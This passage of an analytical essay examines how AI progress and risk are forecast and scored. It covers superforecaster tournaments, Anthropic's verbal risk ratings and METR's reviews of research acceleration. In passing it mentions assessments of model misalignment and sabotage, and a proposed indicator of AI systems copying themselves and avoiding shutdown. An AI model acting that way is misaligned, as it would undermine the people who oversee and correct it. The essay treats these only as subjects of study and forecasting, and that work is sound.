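The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute suggests taking these forecasts seriously because AI systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench. But in its own tournament, the institute found no sign that people who forecast accurately over two or three years hold any particular view of the next eighty, and there is no obvious reason to expect language models to differ.

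The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligent AI for decades, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

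## Forecasts made inside AI companies

Superforecasters and expert panels judge AI mostly from public information, which leaves out some of the most capable models. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal system called Model 2 that appeared to be more powerful than its best product, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

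Like an intelligence agency, a leading AI company knows things that outsiders don't and writes judgments about risk, often in words rather than numbers, for people who have to act on them. But an agency mostly forecasts what foreign governments will do, whereas the company forecasts what its own staff and products will do. The company therefore knows its subject better, but it also has a bigger stake in the answer.

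Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus for the company's planned share sale that the core of its business plan is using AI to build better AI. Investors who believe in that plan would welcome news that AI is speeding up research, but the same news can trigger extra duties under the company's safety policy. So a reader can't assume that the company's estimates are biased in one direction and correct for it.

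### What "very unlikely" rests on

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that it has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this conclusion. Based on two of them, which draw on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, it judges such misalignment "unlikely". Based on the other two, which concern the effects of training, it judges it "somewhat unlikely".

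Whether four such arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that "unlikely" means 30 percent, "somewhat unlikely" means 40 percent, and each argument starts from even odds. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If the arguments are independent, their odds multiply:

(3/7) × (3/7) × (2/3) × (2/3) ≈ 0.08

That is a probability of about 8 percent, which American intelligence analysts would also call "very unlikely". If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability stays between 30 and 40 percent. The two training arguments probably overlap somewhat, so the probability should be somewhere in between.

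Anthropic states other conclusions as "expected harm", which combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. A "low" expected harm could mean a fair chance of a small accident or a tiny chance of a disaster. Nobody can check such a statement against events without first separating the likelihood from the severity.

Verbal ratings also don't show how much an estimate has changed. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In 2025 it had called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reader can tell that the company became more worried, but not whether its estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

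METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February judgment that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had based this partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the judgment. But by then further tests had shown that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research on its own in key areas, so METR accepted the conclusion while calling the report's evidence "inadequate".

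An intelligence agency's validity study did roughly this in the 1950s. It also shows why reviewing a forecast's reasoning and scoring its accuracy are separate jobs, since in this case a weak argument led to a conclusion that held up.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

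This question is clearer than most that intelligence reports address because it contains a number, but someone still has to choose the baseline. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If progress is now 1.9 times the earlier average, but the fastest earlier stretch was 20 percent above that average, the ratio is only about 1.6. Anthropic also updated the threshold between its February and August reports, so a forecast about the old threshold might not apply to the new one.

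Anthropic wrote in the public August report, which covered models up to July 15, that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR's staff also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

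The public statement, "less than a factor of 2", was true but not very informative, because it fits a factor of 1.1 as well as 1.97. If errors were equally likely in either direction, an estimate of 1.97 implies almost an even chance that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, so it would have put the chance lower, perhaps at a third. Few readers of the statement would have guessed that. The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs was similarly uninformative, if they really did put the odds at 30 percent in private. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

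METR's wording was not much easier to score. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. So "plausible" here meant a chance that most of them put below 50 percent but that was too large to ignore, and the agencies' official scale has no such word.

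### METR's look inside

On November 5, the same day as that review, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

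The evidence METR could publish was a composite of many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so anyone who took it as the whole uncertainty would be overconfident. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

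METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI has added 80 percent of the old pace and other causes have added 20 percent.

Inside information mattered a great deal here, whereas access to secrets seems to have made little difference on the classified prediction market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), points out that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration. The scores of unreleased models made that much harder to believe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He may not have been forecasting exactly what METR measured, but his estimate was too low, like most outsiders' forecasts about AI.

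Staff opinion was a much looser guide. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) how this can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two or three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 to account for ideas getting harder to find.

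We shouldn't read too much into the match with 12, because Cotra's figure depends on simple assumptions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But it does show why we can learn little about whether the company has crossed a threshold for overall progress from staff feeling 12 times faster.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. People tend to give secret information extra weight, and outsiders can't tell whether METR did.

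METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but its terms have varied. For a September summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit the text. In October, Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the misalignment argument, but it redacted nothing.

### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly that autumn. In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we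 expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed in current models.

The last two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is about where research is heading. The policy allows this, since the threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because a benchmark score appears only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will take its precautions late. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration supports this reasoning.

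If a company counts a threshold as met because of what it expects to happen, that judgment is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' results, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

It is also unclear how sure the company has to be before it "expects" a doubling. The word normally suggests a probability above 50 percent, but a warning is often justified well below that. If a doubling without precautions would be ten times as bad as taking the precautions, they are worth taking at any probability above 10 percent. A company following that rule would raise many false alarms even if it forecast well. Unless it stated its probability, nobody could later tell a sensible false alarm from a bad forecast.

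The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behavior by staff and models. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the policy's stricter recommendations for the whole industry.

### Which of these forecasts could be scored

| Judgment | How it was stated | When events could settle it | Check so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: catastrophe from its models automating research | "very low" risk | Only a catastrophe would say much | METR agreed, but not with the evidence |
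| Anthropic, August: pace of progress in July | less than 2 times the baseline | Already, with internal data | METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator |
| Greenblatt: speedup in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | After the end of 2026 | METR estimated about 2 for Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November 10: future pace | expects a doubling | No date given | Impossible without a date |

Explaining Anthropic's caution, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the missing evidence made it harder for outsiders to verify METR's work, but said that the evidence had commercial value and might help rival companies speed up their own research. Even a critic of the AI race might share the concern about rivals, since helping them accelerate is also a safety problem.

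The first reason is weaker, because someone who is unsure of a figure can give a range. In August the company wrote "less than a factor of 2", and in September, according to Mowshowitz, it put the speedup at 1.5 or more. It could have written "probably between 1.5 and 2, with a one in three chance of more", which fits in one sentence and reveals little about how the research works.

Companies that want to keep their forecasts secret could still have them scored. METR has already seen some of Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. Once that model exists, METR could compare the forecasts with the actual results and publish only the score. If METR reported, for example, that events given an 80 percent chance happened 60 percent of the time, readers could judge how far to trust the company's next forecast, and rivals would learn nothing about how to train a model.

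Forecasters inside AI companies would have plenty of results to predict, since Anthropic gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 alone on 212 benchmarks. But a single model's scores tend to rise and fall together, so establishing a forecasting record would take many models. The company also decides how much computing power to use and when to release a model, so it could help its own forecasts come true. An outside body would have to write the questions and finalize them before training ends.

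This method can't test forecasts of the catastrophic risks themselves. If one company puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent, another puts it at 2 percent and nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0004. Showing which company was right would take a far longer record than anyone has.

Smaller claims that support the big ones can be scored, and some have already proved false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake. If its staff had estimated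 the probability that the filters covered all the traffic they should, that forecast could have been scored once the gap was known.

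## Which practices carry over to forecasting AI

An AI company that wants better forecasts could copy the numerical probabilities and reviews used by Barnes's unit, the teams and formulas for combining forecasts used in the IARPA tournament, or the validity studies done by Kent's office. Each worked, or seemed to work, under particular conditions, and the forecasters in the scored studies didn't all err in the same direction.

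| Forecasts | Who chose the questions | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | The estimators | Expected too many countries to seek the bomb |
| American nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | The estimators | Few errors, with slightly more misses than false alarms |
| Canadian intelligence reports | Analysts and their managers | Too cautious |
| IARPA volunteers, taken singly | IARPA | Slightly too certain |
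| Classified market, on questions from reports | Researchers | Expected too many events |
| Officials at defense colleges | A researcher | Far too certain |
| AI benchmark forecasts from 2022 | Researchers | Expected too little progress |

Making every forecast less certain, or every forecast more certain, will help some of these groups and hurt others. Telling officials to be less certain improved their scores, but the same advice would have made the Canadian reports worse. Practices that help both overconfident and underconfident forecasters are safer to borrow.

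The kind of question matters too. Capability questions, such as how well a model will score on a test next December, resolve within a year or two and come in large numbers. Risk questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, resolve late or never, and there are no past cases to count. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, point out that nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. Someone who is well calibrated about next year's exam scores may be badly calibrated about human-level AI. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

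### Numbers and scores

Writing probabilities as numbers is the easiest practice to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the subject. Rounding forecasts to coarser scales made every group in the tournament less accurate, which is strong evidence that numbers preserve information. Friedman, in comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, said the gains were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. The gains may look large partly because they are divided by very small scores. But numbers are also useful for rare events because the lowest phrase on the American scale starts at 1 percent, so an analyst who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance has no phrase for it.

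Numerical forecasts don't help much if the event is vague. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey asking AI researchers about two events that sound much alike. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

The evidence for scoring is more mixed. Untrained volunteers in the tournament saw their scores and didn't improve from year to year. But people seem to forecast better when they know they will be scored. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They told one group that the five most accurate people would win $100, and another that a random draw would pick the winners. The typical person in the scored group was about 0.2 standard deviations more accurate than in the other group, and spent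 about four minutes longer on the survey. Nobody had seen any results yet, so the gain came from effort rather than learning.

AI companies could get this benefit immediately by scoring their staff's forecasts of the next model's test results. This would be useful because people who work with a technology every day can badly misjudge it. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

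Forecasters would find it harder to learn from their scores, because AI tests stop distinguishing the leading models once they all score highly. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on the MMLU benchmark in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and after that the leading models clustered in the high 80s. A forecaster who had learned how fast MMLU scores rise would have had to start again with a harder test. Risk questions have no results to learn from.

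### Training and teams

Random assignment provided good evidence for training and ordinary teams, but a reanalysis has weakened it. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, reanalyzed 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from the IARPA tournament. The usual method averages a person's scores from the day of their first forecast, so someone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious can look skilled. When they used scores that took timing into account, they found no link between accuracy and either training or ordinary teams, and only the elite teams of superforecasters still stood out.

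One suggested explanation is that training and organizing a team take time, which delays people's forecasts. Another is that the study missed a small but real gain, because its test for statistical significance was very strict and the original gains from training were only 6 to 11 percent. Either way, a company that needs forecasts on the first day shouldn't expect much from an hour's training alone.

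Training may carry over to AI especially badly because its most useful lesson was to start from similar past cases, and forecasters disagree about which cases are similar to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project with 22 people, the skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Both groups were reasoning from past cases, and training can't settle which comparison is right. It could still teach narrower lessons for questions about AI capabilities, such as thinking in odds instead of percentage points.

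Teams work by pooling what their members know, so they should suit capability questions, especially inside a company where the best evidence is secret. There is little evidence that they settle disagreements about risk. In the follow-up project, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours over eight weeks and the worried participants 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after GPT-4's release. Nobody can check whether either group became more accurate.

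### Choosing forecasters by their record

Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy has the strongest support of any practice here. Schuler and colleagues found that thinking styles and personality explained little of the difference in accuracy, and concluded that past accuracy is the best available guide to future accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research that treats forecasting skill as a stable trait. But this research mostly concerns world politics, and building a record can mean waiting several months or asking more than 100 questions that will soon resolve (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

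There are enough AI capability questions to reach that number, but many of them depend on how fast AI progresses overall. Suppose a thousand people forecast a hundred benchmarks, and half of them expect fast progress and half slow progress for no good reason. If progress turns out to be fast, nearly all of the top 2 percent will come from the fast half. An organization that hires them will have selected for an opinion, and will get bad forecasts if progress slows. IARPA's questions ranged from currencies to coups, so one lucky opinion couldn't raise anyone's score very much.

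A good record of forecasting politics doesn't ensure accuracy on AI, since superforecasters did worse than specialists on the 2022 AI questions. Arb, the consultancy that looked into the 30 percent claim, had suggested in March 2022, before that tournament began, that knowledge of the subject might matter more in forecasting AI than in forecasting geopolitics. It argued that nobody can predict how AI systems will improve with more computing power without understanding how they work. Arb proposed recruiting machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, then selecting among them by accuracy. It was only 40 percent confident in this.

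The specialists' lead on the AI questions gives the idea some support, but their forecasts were still badly wrong. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Profession made little difference on the later expert panel, and the FrontierMath forecasts that proved accurate came from AI Digest's readers, who shared a strong interest in AI but not a profession.

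Few studies in other fields compare forecasters with subject experts. In the best one Arb found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally, and in an unpublished one, forecasters had an advantage of about 3 percent. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each kind of expertise deserves. For questions about AI capabilities, it is probably sensible to recruit both kinds of people, score them on AI questions, and keep whoever does well across several years and types of question. Neither group has a track record on questions about AI risk.

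### Averages and corrections

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy in almost every study that tested it, but it depends on people making different mistakes. AI forecasters read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so their errors overlap. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast reflected their shared belief that progress would be slow. The median was still more accurate than the typical individual over all the questions combined, so averaging is worth doing for AI too.

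When forecasts of AI risk are combined, the method of averaging can matter more than the opinions. If a worried person puts the risk at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it at 0.12 percent, their plain average is about 10 percent. The Good Judgment Project's formula takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7 percent. Squaring those odds to make the forecast more extreme gives 0.03 percent, which is lower than the skeptic's own estimate. The project could use past tournament results to find out which version worked best, but there are no past results for AI catastrophes.

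Recalibration has the same weakness, because it assumes that forecasters will keep making the mistakes they made before. The formula fitted to the Canadian reports turns a 10 percent forecast into about 0.8 percent. This lowers the Brier penalty from 0.01 to almost zero if the event doesn't happen, but raises it from 0.81 to 0.98 if it does. The correction therefore improves the average score only when fewer than about 5 percent of such events happen. That was presumably true of the Canadian analysts' 10 percent forecasts, but several AI milestones that forecasters gave probabilities of around 10 percent have happened. Applying the formula to the superforecasters' forecasts for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament would have worsened their average score from 0.82 to 0.97.

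The general literature would have led to the same mistake. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), a paper on correcting finished forecasts, reports that most studies find overconfidence and that people tend to overestimate rare events. Anyone who relied on these findings in 2022 would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

A correction fitted to AI forecasts would raise them instead, but it might soon be out of date. By 2026, superforecasters expected faster growth than experts did in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Forecasters who have already adjusted for their past errors don't need a further correction. The correction that makes a set of probabilities add up to 100 percent doesn't go out of date in this way, and it would work equally well on the probabilities a panel gives to slow, moderate and rapid progress.

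### Post-mortems and outside review

The evidence that post-mortems improve forecasts is weak, because the validity studies of the 1950s are only one of several possible reasons the nuclear estimates improved. But post-mortems can be done before a forecast resolves. In 1960 the estimators could see that Sweden had not started the program they expected, years before the forecast period ended. A company could likewise check which of the warning signs expected in last year's risk report had appeared. Post-mortems are therefore one of the few practices that suit risk questions as well as capability questions, although they can only check the reasoning behind a forecast, not its probability.

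The value of outside review is also hard to judge. Managers questioned every forecast in Barnes's unit, which may explain both its accuracy and its caution, but no study isolated the effect. There is another reason to review AI forecasts, which is that companies can influence the results that settle them. A forecaster can be right about what a model can do and still lose points because a company presented it flatteringly. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. The version of a model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

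Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They also note that influential models of when AGI will arrive usually come from one person or team, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. Other researchers can check these models without waiting for AGI, by looking for coding errors and by varying the assumptions to see how far the predicted date moves.

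### Why quiet years prove little

None of these practices makes it easy to score a small probability of disaster. Suppose a panel gives each of twenty unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 82 percent (0.99²⁰) if the panel is right, and 54 percent (0.97²⁰) if the true rate is 3 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the 1 percent rate only about a 60 percent chance of being the true one.

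It takes about 300 cases without a disaster to show that the rate is probably no higher than about 1 percent, because at 1 percent the chance of seeing no disasters in 300 cases is about 5 percent. Doing the same for 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases. The cases also have to be independent and alike. Three hundred AI models released without a catastrophe wouldn't meet this condition if each was more capable than the last, since the danger may come only with the more capable ones. And nobody would be left to score a forecast about extinction if extinction happened.

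People who write questions for testing forecasters avoid those with almost certain answers, because such questions reveal little about skill. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, includes instructions for a language model to look for questions whose answers are not almost certain. By that standard, "Will AI kill a tenth of humanity next year?" is a bad question, because nearly every forecaster will say no and get an excellent score. The questions that best separate good forecasters from bad ones are therefore often not the ones that matter most to someone managing a catastrophic risk.

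### Stand-ins for outcomes

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Researchers have tried several ways around these problems.

One practice that carries over is to look for questions that will be settled soon and whose answers should change people's minds about the long run. The 22 participants in the follow-up project searched for such questions, and one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would relax somewhat if it didn't. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average,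 narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Even questions about events that sound decisive provided little information. In the institute's example, a person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent would lower it to 6.2 percent if some event happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. If the event has a 20 percent chance, the question is worth only 5 to 10 percent as much as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. No single question is likely to do much better, because two groups who agreed that one event would settle the matter would probably already disagree less.

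The indicators that are easiest to score, such as near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, were among the least useful, because participants didn't regard them as strong reasons to change their minds about risk. This makes sense because the two groups already agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the skeptics by 2450, and even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks can't show which date is closer.

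A more modest approach is to forecast quantities instead of rare yes-or-no events. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds numerical questions about middling outcomes more useful than binary questions about rare ones. For AI, this could mean forecasting how many times companies will report next year that a model broke out of its test environment. Forecasters could check their predictions against these counts, but they would still have to judge how often small failures lead to large ones.

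Conditional questions address a different complaint, that governments can't tell what to do from a probability alone. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how AI timelines would change under different policies. Such estimates can confuse cause and effect, because governments tend to act when things are already going badly. Karger, Monrad and colleagues try to avoid this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with a forecast that assumes nothing about the policy. This makes the question clearer but harder to score, because the government either adopts the policy or doesn't, so at least one of the forecasts describes a world that nobody will observe.

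In reciprocal scoring, forecasters work in separate groups and win prizes for predicting the other group's median forecast. If they expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. In the online experiment, people rewarded this way were as accurate on the main measure as people rewarded for matching the actual outcome. On a second measure, which covered their whole range of uncertainty, they did slightly worse than the outcome-rewarded group but still beat the unscored group.

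The experiment is weaker support than it looks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who had a prize for real accuracy, rather than those of an equal group that was also predicting them. The experiment shows that people can predict the forecasts of a trusted group of experts, but not that two groups will stay honest when they have only each other to predict.

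Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss two ways that reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, could go wrong. If three people win a prize for giving the same answer about deaths from future pandemics, they can all write "zero" and collect it. The way to prevent this is for everyone to know that at least one of them will do the work properly. Information that only one person has is a harder problem, because forecasters are rewarded for guessing what others believe. Karger and colleagues reply that if a team of 50 share what they find, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that they all miss an article that each has a 10 percent chance of finding.

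That reply works for newspapers but not for AI companies, whose secrets outsiders have no chance of finding. It also doesn't address mistakes that everyone makes. Suppose a participant in 2022 thought AI had a 60 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but knew that superforecasters thought it very unlikely. Under reciprocal scoring, that person would have scored best by answering about 2 percent, the superforecasters' figure.

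Using these scores to find talent has the same weakness. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, judging people by how well they predict the crowd's forecast works almost as well as judging them by actual results, and it gives an answer immediately. It can also remove some luck, because an unlikely outcome doesn't lower the score of a sensible forecast. But this only works where the crowd is fairly accurate. The crowd usually has been in world politics, while its forecasts of AI capabilities have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction, and a test that rewards agreement would miss the people who saw the error.

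Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think the effort would be worthwhile even if the gains were modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake. Decisions about whether to release a model or which safeguards to require fall within that span. Forecasters can score many of the smaller predictions behind their advice on such decisions, though they can't wait for a catastrophe to score the advice itself.
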